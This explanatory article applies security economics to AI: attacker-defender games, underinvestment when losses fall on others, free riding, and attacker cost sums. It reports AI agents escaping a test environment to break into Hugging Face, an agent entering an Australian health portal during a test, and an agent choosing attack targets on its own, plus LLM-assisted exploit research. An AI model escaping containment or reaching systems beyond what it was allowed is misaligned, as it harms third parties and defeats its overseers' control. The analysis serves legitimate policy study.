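# Security incentives in AI: why developers, users, regulators and attackers spend as they do when threats are diffuse

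## Who pays for AI security, who suffers when it fails, and what makes a threat diffuse

Security economics is the study of how much people, firms and governments spend on protecting computer systems, and why the amount that suits them is often wrong for others. Researchers treat a break-in as the result of choices by several parties, and ask who could have prevented it, what prevention would have cost, and who paid for the damage. The same questions now apply to artificial intelligence (AI), both when someone attacks an AI system and when an AI system carries out the attack.

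In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their environment during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the test and was in the best position to contain it. But Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced its credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### The parties

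A *developer* is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task. It chooses how much to test the model, how tightly to contain it and how closely to watch its use. It pays for the staff and computing power this takes, and the work delays its releases. After a failure it can lose customers and reputation and have to pay damages in court, though much of the harm may fall on others. A *deployer*, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website, builds a product or service on a developer's model. It decides which data and tools the product can reach and pays for monitoring. It can lose customers because of a fault in a model it did not train.

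*Users* put the system to work. They choose what to buy and how much to entrust to it. The second choice matters most with *agents*, AI systems that act on their own through software tools. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, urged organisations to limit agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). These precautions involve trade-offs, since an agent with less access does less work. A user who skips them risks their own data and sometimes other people's.

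*Attackers* choose whether to attack, whom, and how. They pay for tools and labour and risk getting caught. AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute", according to the NCSC's annual report, quoted in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). *Regulators* choose rules and how hard to enforce them, which takes staff and political goodwill. They can lose by failing to act before a disaster or by burdening an industry their country wants to keep. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, thinks durable international governance of AI may come only after a crisis, once the political damage from inaction clearly outweighs the burden of coordinating.

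*Third parties* are people or organizations harmed by an AI system they did not make, sell or use. Hugging Face was one in July because, although it uses AI itself, it had no part in OpenAI's test. Third parties can take ordinary precautions, but they have no say in how much the developer spends on security. Roles can also overlap, as when OpenAI was both developer and user of the models it was testing.

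### A game between a deployer and an attacker

Economists call a situation a *game* when each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. They describe a game by listing the players, the actions open to each, the payoffs, and what each player knows. The players need not calculate perfectly. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) covers models in which players follow rules of thumb or see only part of what the others do.

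In this small game with invented numbers, a deployer either pays 3 for a defence or goes without, and an attacker either spends 2 on an attack or stays away. An attack succeeds 80% of the time against an undefended system and 20% against a defended one. A successful attack brings the attacker 5 and costs the deployer 10. Each cell gives the deployer's average payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
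|---|---|---|
| **Deployer defends** | −5, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Deployer does not defend** | −8, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the top left cell, for example, the deployer spends 3 and expects to lose another 2 (20% of 10), while the attacker spends 2 and expects to gain 1 (20% of 5).

A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the attacker attacks, the deployer's best response is to defend, for a payoff of −5 instead of −8. If the attacker doesn't attack, the deployer's best response is to save the money. The attacker's best response is to attack an undefended system and leave a defended one alone.

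A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. No cell of this table is an equilibrium, because in each one at least one party would gain by switching. In equilibrium, both parties choose at random. The deployer defends with probability two thirds, the attacker attacks with probability one half, and the deployer loses 4 on average. The two thirds can also represent the share of deployers with a defence in a large group of similar ones.

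The result changes in a *Stackelberg game*, where one party commits first and the other sees that commitment before responding. If the deployer visibly installs the defence, the attacker goes elsewhere and the deployer loses only the 3 it spent. Recent research builds on both set-ups. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses the same pairs of choices, attack or not and defend or not, with AI improving both attack and defence. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) includes a proof that, other things equal, making attack routes less rewarding can shrink but never enlarge the set of attackers who gain from attacking.

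### When the loss falls on someone else

Suppose the deployer bears only 3 of the 10 in damage from a successful attack, third parties bear the other 7, and nothing else changes. If the deployer leaves the system open, the attacker attacks and the deployer expects to lose 2.4 (80% of 3). The defence costs 3, so the deployer goes without it, even if committing to it first would deter the attacker entirely. The deployer and third parties together then expect to lose 8, which is more than the defence would have cost.

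The 5.6 of expected loss that lands on third parties is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The *private optimum*, the spending that is best for the party that pays, is zero here. The *social optimum*, the spending that is best when everyone's costs and losses count, is 3. (The attacker's takings do not count as a benefit.)

A long power cut costs society far more than the utility loses in revenue, so Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, expect utilities to underinvest in protection. An externality like this is a reason to look for a gap between private choices and the social optimum, but the gap may be small. Their survey also describes a family of security games, studied by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in which the Nash equilibrium often left the players only slightly worse off than the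 social optimum would have.

The idea that this kind of calculation causes much bad security goes back to Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to a lack of better access controls, cryptographic proofs and firewalls. Trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails. He borrowed an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which a computer owner might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using the machine to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

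His best-known example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer mistaken or dishonest. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

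That last detail doesn't fit a simple theory in which whoever escapes the loss spends too little. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), explain it by *moral hazard*, taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Staff at British banks knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became lazy, and a large budget bought little protection. The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks surely differed in other ways too. Still, it gives a reason not to judge how careful an organization is by how much it spends.

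Another problem is *information asymmetry*, in which one side of a deal, usually the seller, knows more about the product's security than the other. A similar gap can exist between a developer and someone it has no deal with. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, working on an internal test about public medical spending, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026), OpenAI noticed in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. The company said it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the government's systems had missed the intrusion, so for some weeks only OpenAI knew there was a problem to fix.

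### Three ways for a threat to be diffuse

A *diffuse threat* comes from many possible attackers, inflicts a small loss on each of many victims, or has many contributing causes, so no one party has a strong reason to pay to prevent it. People often confuse these three senses, but each weakens the reason to pay in a different way.

When there are many attackers, stopping one achieves little. In a 2025 forecast, the NCSC thought it almost certain that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, because only the most capable states could build their own. By November 2026, the agency was reporting a rise since September in attacks with autonomous hacking tools, some of which are free to download (UA.News, *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers run these tools on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial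 ones (Folha de Pernambuco, *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, 2026). A developer that bans an attacker bears the cost of finding them, and the attacker can switch to another model the same day.

When a harm is spread across many victims, the total loss may be large even though no one loses enough to justify legal action. Suppose an AI-written scam takes $40 from each of 100,000 people. The damage is $4 million, but no victim has a reason to hire a lawyer. Many will not report the scam, which makes the total damage hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is still limited.

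When a harm has many causes, several parties could each have prevented it, and each can blame the others. In the Hugging Face break-in, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the models left OpenAI's test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software, then used an access point that a customer of the cloud firm Modal had left unsecured. They got into Hugging Face through weaknesses in its own data processing. A fix at any of these points might have stopped the intrusion, though the agent tried about 17,600 actions and might have found another way. The threat was hardly diffuse in the other two senses, because one developer's models carried out the break-in and the main victim was large, technically expert and quick to go public.

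### Why firms invest less against diffuse harms

Bengio, Clare and colleagues, who surveyed the evidence on general-purpose AI with guidance from more than 100 experts, argue that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety measures when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. They treat this as a market failure. In their example, people use AI to make sexual imagery of others without their consent, and the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product.

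A line of algebra makes the mechanism plain. Let *Δp* be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the probability of a failure, *L* the total loss if the failure happens, and *s* the share of that loss that comes back to the firm through lost sales, fines or damages. Then

- value of the safeguard to the firm = *Δp* × *s* × *L*
- value of the safeguard to everyone = *Δp* × *L*

and the firm buys it only if the first figure exceeds the price. In the example above, a visible defence cut the probability of a successful attack from 80% to zero and *s* was 0.3, which gives 2.4 against 8. Diffuse harm lowers *s* because people with small losses rarely claim. So does harm that is hard to trace, since a claim needs a defendant. Delay works a little differently: a firm gives less weight to a bill due in ten years than to one due now, and the managers who made the saving may have left by then.

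Responsibility for harm is harder than usual to trace in AI. The developer, the builder of an application, the deployer and the user can all share responsibility for a single harm, and outsiders see little of how any of them managed the risk. Bengio and colleagues note that a few models now underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault can cause *correlated losses*, which affect many parties at once.

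The report's argument is cautiously worded and based on reasoning about incentives, and it does not include a measurement of how far spending falls short. Also, *s* is never quite zero for a well-known company. Forlini writes that OpenAI came under heavy pressure to explain itself after the July break-in, and it withdrew one of the models involved even from its own researchers. But that pressure depended on people knowing whom to blame. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was behind it. The public learned that from OpenAI five days later.

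### Too little, too much, or the wrong thing

The theory most directly predicts underspending, and officials see plenty of it. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November 2026 that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap" (ITPro, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, 2026). He meant that organisations tolerated old weaknesses for years because few attackers found them, and that AI now finds them quickly.

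Incentives can also produce overspending, though this gets less attention. Moore and Anderson point out that most players in the security business gain when people overestimate the danger. In 2009 the chief security officer of the telephone company AT&T told the US Congress that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year in profit, a sum larger than the entire information technology industry. A buyer who believes such figures will pay for more protection than the risk warrants. Software companies tend to neglect security while they are winning a market. Anderson and Moore say these companies later add too much, because tight controls make it harder for customers to leave.

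Money can also go to the wrong thing, as it did at the European banks. Secrecy is a common example. The game-theoretic analysis in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) finds that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting wide scrutiny.

After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to an open model on their own machines. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against such filters. A provider has good reason to worry about bad press for helping an attacker, and much less reason to worry about the hours a defender loses when wrongly blocked.

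## Why parties spend too little when losses and protection are shared

The deployer in the earlier table could only buy a defence or go without. Most firms also have to decide how much to spend. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models that decision, and much later work builds on its model. The model describes a single firm that bears all its own losses, so it is a useful baseline for cases where the losses or the protection are shared with others.

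### One firm that bears its own losses

Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and *L* the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The firm spends *z*, which lowers the probability of a breach from *v* to *S*. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers *S* by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of money gets *S* all the way to zero. One formula that behaves this way is

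- *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β*

where *α* and *β* describe how much protection money buys. The firm wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss, *z* + *SL*, so it should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. An extra dollar saves *αβvL*/(*αz* + 1)^(*β* + 1). Setting that equal to 1 and solving for *z* gives the best level of spending:

- *z*\* = [(*αβvL*)^(1/(*β* + 1)) − 1]/*α*

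If *αβvL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

In an invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, *v* = 0.5, *L* = 20, *α* = 10 and *β* = 1. Then *αβvL* is 100, its square root is 10, and the firm spends 0.9. This reduces the probability of a breach from 50% to 5% and the expected loss from 10 to 1, so the total cost, including the spending, is 1.9. Doubling the budget to 1.8 would reduce the expected loss by only about another 0.47, which is less than the extra 0.9 spent.

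That is 9% of the expected loss of 10. For this formula and one other, *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1), Gordon and Loeb show that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. They left open whether this ceiling holds for every formula that meets their assumptions, and Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it doesn't. Willemson considers a threat that a large enough budget would remove altogether. If removing it costs 10 and the expected loss is also 10, a firm can do best by spending close to 5, half the expected loss. He then adjusts the formula so that it meets all the original assumptions and still gives a figure near 50%. If he drops a technical condition on the curve's smoothness, the figure can approach 100%. In those cases each dollar buys almost as much protection as the one before, so a firm that finds the first dollar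 worthwhile has little reason to stop.

The 37% ceiling therefore depends on how fast the returns to spending fall. Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's formulas matches any real system.

The model also implies that a more vulnerable system does not always justify more spending. With the second formula and the example's values of *α* and *L*, the best spending is about 6.8 when *v* is 0.99 and zero when *v* is 0.995. A system that almost every attack defeats can be too expensive to fix, and a firm may do better to protect something else or take the system offline.

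Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, so they exclude catastrophic losses and public assets. Their model leaves out some of the AI failures that worry people most. They also hold the chance of an attack fixed, whereas *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who invests too.

### When others bear part of the loss

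A firm that bears only a share *s* of the loss makes the same calculation with *sL* in place of *L*. The rest of the example is unchanged, and the last column shows the firm's spending plus everyone's expected losses.

| Firm's share of the loss | Firm spends | Probability of a breach | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 5% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 7% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
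| 25% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 4% | 0.1 | 25% | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 50% | 0.1 | 10 |

A firm that bears only half the loss spends a third less on security, but the total cost to everyone rises by only about 0.1, because the last dollars it would have spent reduce the expected loss by little more than they cost. When the firm's share of the loss is very small, it also cuts the spending that prevents most of the loss. A firm that bears 1% of the loss spends nothing, although spending 0.9 would have cut the expected loss by 9.

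A large company that loses half its customers after a breach may therefore spend close to the right amount, even if strangers bear half the damage. Diffuse threats are worse because they can lower *s* towards the values at the bottom of the table.

A firm's clients can bear some of the loss from an attack. In the model in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, a firm's security spending protects its clients as well as itself, but clients cannot see how much it spends. Firms can try to signal their spending to attract clients, but they still spend too little. In the model, making firms bear more of their clients' losses corrects this underspending.

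### Many firms, one shared defence

Firms often share protection as well as losses. If several companies rely on the same piece of software, each company's work to secure it protects the others. A company can then *free ride*, spending less because others' spending already protects it. How much companies free ride depends on how their efforts combine. Varian analyzes three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which Anderson and Moore illustrate with a medieval city. In the *weakest link* case, the city is under siege and each family guards a stretch of the wall, so the city's safety depends on the laziest family. In the *total effort* case, the city fights a war of attrition and everyone's efforts add up. In the *best shot* case, two champions settle the matter by single combat, so only the best knight's effort counts.

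Total effort is the easiest to put numbers on. Suppose 100 firms rely on one system, and a breach costs each of them 10. A unit of effort costs 1, and if the firms' efforts add up to *X*, the probability of a breach is e^(−*X*). One more unit of effort saves the firm that pays for it 10e^(−*X*), so firms stop when that equals 1, which happens at *X* = 2.3. But the same unit saves all the firms together 1,000e^(−*X*), and counted that way it stays worthwhile until *X* = 6.9. In equilibrium the probability of a breach is 10%, and at the social optimum it is 0.1%. Adding the expected losses to the effort, the firms bear a total cost of 102 in equilibrium, when they could have had 8. (These numbers are invented, as are all those in the examples below.)

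The same formula shows what happens when a fixed amount of damage spreads over more victims. In each row, a breach does 1,000 of damage in total, and the best total effort is 6.9.

| Number of firms | Loss to each | Total effort in equilibrium | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The threat is equally bad in every row, and in the last one nobody does anything about it.

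If the firms are identical, the model does not determine how they divide the work. If they differ, Varian shows that the firm with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all of it and the rest free ride. For example, if one of the 100 firms would lose 20 instead of 10, it pays for 3.0 units by itself, and no other firm gains by adding more. Ideally, whoever can do the work most cheaply would do it, but a firm with much more to lose can end up paying even if someone else could have fixed the problem for half the money.

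Underspending can get worse when one firm moves first. Suppose one firm has 10 to lose and another has 12. If they choose at the same time, the firm with 12 to lose pays for 2.5 units of protection. If it can visibly commit to buying none, the other firm pays for 2.3 instead. The system is then slightly less safe, and the firm with less to lose pays for all the protection. With the other firm's loss fixed at 10, the firm with more at stake prefers to commit to buying none until its own loss reaches about 49. A company that announces early and credibly that it has no budget for a shared problem may be using this strategy, or it may actually lack the money.

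Weakest-link problems give firms less room to free ride, because a firm that slacks off lowers its own security too. But no firm gains from doing more than the least careful one. Any common level of effort, including none, is therefore an equilibrium, up to the point where more effort stops being worthwhile. Varian regards the highest of these equilibria as the likely one, since everyone prefers it. When firms are identical, it is also the social optimum.

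Real firms differ in how much they gain from protection, and when the probability of a breach depends on the smallest effort, the firm with the least to gain sets the level for all. Under this rule, the 100 firms in the earlier example, which would each lose 10 from a breach, can all settle on spending 2.3 each. If one of them would lose only 2, it spends only 0.7, the others have no reason to spend more, and the probability of a breach rises from 10% to 50%. The other 99 firms could compensate it for spending 2.3 by paying less than 0.01 each. But somebody has to identify that firm and arrange the payment, and the more firms there are, the more likely it is that one of them has little at stake or finds protection expensive.

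In the best-shot case only the largest effort counts, so only one firm should do the work. In the two-firm example, either firm can end up doing it, and each has a reason to wait for the other. If the firm with 10 to lose has already done 2.3 units, the firm with 12 to lose can't improve protection by adding a little more. It would have to do all 2.5 units itself, and it is better off doing nothing. Varian is therefore not quite right to treat this case as equivalent to total effort, where the firm with the strongest incentive does the work.

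### Protecting the system or protecting yourself

A firm can also spend money to reduce the harm a breach does, for example by keeping backups. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang call this *self-insurance*, and in their security games each player divides its money between self-insurance and protection. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) describes a similar game by Fultz and Grossklags, in which each computer on a network can pay towards the safety of the whole network, its own safety, or both. Unlike money spent on the whole network, money spent on backups helps only the owner.

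This can leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of the 100 firms in the total-effort example can pay 0.6 for backups that cut its loss from a breach from 10 to 2. When the probability of a breach is 10%, backups cut a firm's expected loss by 0.8, so every firm buys them. With only 2 at stake for each firm, total effort on the shared system falls from 2.3 to 0.7, and the probability of a breach rises to 50%. Each firm's total cost rises from about 1.0 to 1.6. No firm wants to give up its backups, because breaches are now common and each would cost it 10 without them.

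If a firm runs its product on one developer's model and keeps a second model as a backup, the backup helps it through an outage but also gives it less reason to report flaws in the first model or press the developer to fix them. Backups still make sense for each firm, and they may make sense for everyone if the shared system can't be fixed anyway. But they don't protect third parties. If a breach exposes a clinic's medical records, the clinic can restore its own copy, but that doesn't make the patients' information private again.

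### When a neighbour's breach becomes your own

In 2003 the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described a different kind of dependence, which they called *interdependent security*. Their best-known example, as Chan and colleagues retell it, is airline baggage. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but it can't practically screen every bag that arrives from other airlines. So an airline that has paid for screening can still lose a plane to a bag that another airline failed to check.

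With two firms, let the loss be 100 and the cost of protection 18. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct hit. It also has a 20% chance of passing trouble to the other firm, and protection does not stop trouble that arrives that way. These are one firm's expected costs:

| | Other firm protects | Other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm protects** | 18 | 38 |
| **This firm does not** | 20 | 36 |

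If a firm protects and its neighbour doesn't, its expected cost is 38, which is 18 for protection plus a 20% chance of losing 100 through the neighbour. If neither protects, each firm's expected cost is 36, because it has a 20% chance of a direct hit and, in the 80% of cases where that doesn't happen, a 20% chance of losing 100 through the neighbour. A firm is therefore better off protecting if the other firm does (18 against 20), but not if the other firm doesn't (38 against 36). "Both protect" and "neither protects" are both equilibria, and each firm's expected cost is twice as high when neither protects.

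Protection against a direct hit is worth 20 to a firm when its neighbour is safe, but only 16 when the neighbour isn't. The firm can lose its 100 only once, and an unsafe neighbour would sometimes have ruined it anyway.

The result is *tipping*, in which helping one firm protect itself leads the others to do the same. With three firms and the same risks, protection is worth 12.8 to a firm with two unprotected neighbours, 16 to a firm with one, and 20 to a firm with none. Suppose protection costs the firms 14, 15 and 18. If none is protected, none has reason to start, because protection is worth 12.8 and costs at least 14. If help lowers the first firm's cost from 14 to 12, it protects itself. Protection is then worth 16 to the firm that pays 15, and once that firm has joined, it is worth 20 to the firm that pays 18. All three will stay protected after the help stops, because protection is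 now worth 20 to each of them.

A small push can achieve a lot, which makes it attractive as policy, but in the two-firm game it works only if protection costs between 16 and 20, because only then are there two equilibria. Between 20 and 36, neither firm will protect itself, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both did, so a temporary push achieves nothing.

The game also assumes that a firm's protection does nothing against risks that come from a neighbour, but Chan and colleagues doubt that this holds for computer security. A firm that monitors its network and restricts what each program can reach will catch some attacks that come in through a supplier. In the two-firm example, if protection stops even slightly more than a tenth of these attacks, each firm prefers to protect whatever its neighbour does, and the bad equilibrium disappears. If protection stops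 all of them and costs 25, each firm wants to protect only if the other doesn't, and the problem becomes ordinary free riding. Before trying to tip an industry into better security, it helps to know how much of the second-hand risk a careful firm can block by itself.

### Financial firms whose AI agents can infect one another

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study a network of institutions that use AI agents, where a compromise at one institution can spread to others. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They examine spending on prevention, which they define as making a dangerous action impossible, for instance by not giving an agent the authority to make payments.

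Each firm pays more for each further bit of prevention, and it counts only its own expected losses. Nagaraj and Lee derive both the amount it chooses and the amount that would be best for all the firms together:

- what firm *i* chooses = *k* × *M*
- what would be best = *k* × *z*

Here *k* rises with the size of the loss and the base rate of attacks and falls with the cost of prevention. *z*, which is not the same as Gordon and Loeb's *z*, is 1 for the firm itself plus every route by which a compromise could spread from it to any firm, with longer routes counting for less. *M* is calculated the same way but includes only the routes that lead back to the original firm. The firm guards only against harm that returns to it, so it ignores the harm it does to everyone else.

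Suppose one firm can infect ten others, none of which can infect anyone. At one of the contagion strengths Nagaraj and Lee use, each link adds 0.12 to *z*, so *z* is 2.2 and *M* is 1. The firm does less than half of what would be best, while the other ten do the right amount because they endanger nobody. A regulator who set the same requirement for all eleven would therefore ask too little of the first firm or too much of the others. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a requirement should grow with a firm's reach through the network, whatever the firm's own risk.

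In their simulation of 200 firms, each able to infect about six others, requiring every firm to take the socially best amount of prevention cuts expected harm by 39.1%. This figure excludes the cost of the extra prevention. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the result shows that the gap can be large but does not estimate it for any real financial system.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that tipping cannot help here. Each firm's best choice is the same whatever its neighbours do, so the firms have no better equilibrium to move to. Only requiring protection or cutting the links between firms would fix the underspending. This contradicts Kunreuther and Heal less than it seems to. Nagaraj and Lee add up the risks from different routes, whereas Kunreuther and Heal account for a firm being able to lose everything only once. The difference matters a lot when each risk is 20% and hardly at all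 when it is 2%. At 2%, protection in the two-firm game is worth 2 if the neighbour is safe and 1.96 if it isn't, so there are two equilibria only if protection costs between 1.96 and 2. Nagaraj and Lee are probably closer to the truth for rare disasters. For attacks that many firms suffer every year, persuading a few large firms to protect themselves first could still help.

### Where AI security problems fit

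Shared open-source code looks like a total-effort problem, at least for testing. Thousands of AI products may rely on the same library, and anyone who looks for flaws in it helps all its users, but most users don't look. Writing the code is a weakest-link problem, because one careless contributor can create a hole that the others' care does not close. Azouvi and Hicks (2022), in *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability*, classify the introduction of bugs as weakest link, testing as total effort, and the system architect's work as best shot. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers.

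AI tools that find and fix flaws reduce the cost of security effort, which makes breaches less likely but doesn't close the gap between the equilibrium and the best attainable outcome. If a unit of effort in the 100-firm example costs 0.1 instead of 1, the equilibrium probability of a breach falls from 10% to 1%. The best attainable probability also falls, from 0.1% to 0.01%, so it is still a hundred times lower than the equilibrium. The model probably underestimates effort, since it includes only the motive of avoiding losses, and some people maintain open-source code for pay, reputation or enjoyment.

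Safeguards against misuse look like a weakest-link problem across rival models, because attackers can switch to the most permissive one. If a free model without safeguards is good enough for a particular kind of misuse, a commercial developer's extra spending on preventing that misuse does little to reduce it.

Varian's weakest-link model may not fit AI developers, for two reasons. First, AI models differ in ability, and an attacker is limited to the best one that will help, which may be much worse than the best one that exists. Strict safeguards on the strongest models can therefore protect people even if weaker models have none. Second, every party in Varian's model suffers when the shared defence fails, so nobody wants to be the weak link, but a developer may lose nothing when a rival's model helps a criminal. Its own safeguards mostly protect third parties and its reputation, so it is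 more like the firm with a small *s* than a family on the city wall.

Vulnerability research, the search for unknown flaws, is largely a best-shot problem, because once one team has found and reported a flaw, other teams' efforts to find it are wasted. But a report protects nobody until the affected firms install the fix, and each has to do that for itself, so spending more on finding flaws does little for firms that don't install the fixes. An unpatched firm can also endanger its neighbours, which is the interdependent-security problem Kunreuther and Heal describe, and this can continue for months after the flaw is found.

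The July break-in at Hugging Face could have been either a best-shot or a weakest-link problem. If the models' route was the only way in, one strong barrier along it would have been enough. That would make it a best-shot problem, which gives each firm on the route a reason to count on the others. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding backup layers can even make a system less reliable, because the people responsible for each layer rely on the rest. If there were several ways in, the outcome depended on the easiest one, and the problem was weakest link. Nobody knows whether there were other ways in, so it is hard to say which firm should have spent more.

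## How attackers choose targets, and what it takes to deter them

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model takes the chance of an attack as given. Criminals who want money determine that chance by attacking only targets they expect to bring in more than the attack costs. How much defence is enough therefore depends on the attacker's costs as well as the defender's, and AI has made attacks much cheaper.

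### The attacker's sum

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple sum for an attacker who is after money. With the cost of each attack shown separately, it is

- profit = *N*(*g* − *c*) − *F*

An attacker spends *F* to find a weakness and make it usable. Each of the *N* victims then yields *g* and costs *c* to attack, so the attacker breaks even when *N* reaches *F*/(*g* − *c*).

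Suppose finding a flaw costs $100,000, each victim yields $10, and *c* is close to zero. (These numbers are invented, like those in all the worked examples below.) The attacker needs 10,000 victims, so a program with 5,000 users is safe however badly written it is. If AI cuts the cost of finding a flaw to $1,000, then 100 victims are enough and the same program is worth attacking. If the cost per victim then rises to $8, the attacker needs 500 victims instead of 100, and above $10 no number is enough.

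Because of this calculation, attackers long had to choose between putting months of work into one rich target, such as a bank, and building one generic attack to use on millions of people. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is the standard example of the generic attack, because almost everyone wants their files back. A particular victim might have paid far more to keep a private message secret, but someone had to spend time finding that message, and no criminal could do that for a million victims.

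The same calculation led attackers to neglect rarely used software. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less to find than a flaw in one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Attackers therefore concentrated on popular products, even though these had the best protection.

Carlini and colleagues argue that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, change attackers' costs in two ways. Models that find simple flaws cheaply lower *F*, which makes rarely used software worth attacking. Models that read and judge a victim's files lower the cost of treating each victim individually, so attackers can tailor their attacks to many victims at once. They tested the second idea on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. A language model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional search tool, but it cost $60 to $100 to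 run, against $1.50. Even if checking the results cost nothing, the model was worth the higher price only if a password brought in more than about 40 cents.

They accepted that some of these attacks were still too expensive in 2025, but based their argument on falling prices. By then GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was more precise at this task than GPT-4 had been at its launch, for a hundredth of the price. They also assumed that models were worse than human experts at finding flaws, which is no longer true as of 2026.

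One case from the summer of 2026 is a partial exception to the prediction about rarely used software. An attacker gave an AI agent a single instruction and left it to work alone. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the agent got stuck on one product, noted that only 84 installations were online, and looked for a more widely used one. Unit 42, the research group that published the case, found that the agent compared ten families of products before settling on more valuable ones. Cheap AI lowers the number of victims an attacker needs, but an attacker who can choose freely will still attack more widely used software first. Obscure software is in more danger once the popular targets have better defences or too many other attackers.

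### Why attackers left most weak targets alone

In 2011 two Microsoft researchers, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, asked in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* why most internet users came to no harm even though so many ignored basic security advice. They argued that an attacker who targets a whole population pays for every attempt, including the failures, and usually can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed. An attack is therefore profitable only if its average gain exceeds its average cost, so it can lose money even when many of its targets would be profitable on their own.

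Suppose one account in 100 has a password that a certain attack can guess, and each of those accounts yields $100. The average attempt then brings in $1. If an attempt takes $5 of the attacker's time, nobody makes it, and the owners of the weak accounts are safe. They are free riding on the other 99%, whose good passwords keep the average low. Security is therefore a total-effort problem, in which each account's safety depends on everyone's combined effort, even though each weak account looks easy to break into by itself.

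If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to 10 cents, the attacker tries every account and robs all the weak ones. The attack stays profitable unless fewer than one account in 1,000 is weak. People who were careless for years without being harmed can lose their protection even if their habits haven't changed. AI may also help attackers tell weak targets from strong ones before spending much on either, which would remove the other protection careless people had.

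Florêncio and Herley also attributed the missing attacks to competition, since attackers who go after the same victims each earn less. Cheap AI increases this competition by bringing in more attackers. It reduces the cost of breaking in more than the cost of turning a break-in into money, which can involve selling stolen data or moving funds past a bank's checks.

Some exposed systems are still not worth attacking. If an attempt costs $5 and one in ten succeeds, a victim has to yield more than $50 for the attacker to profit, and many small websites and home computers don't. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that every exposed system is now worth testing because an agent can do it for a few dollars.

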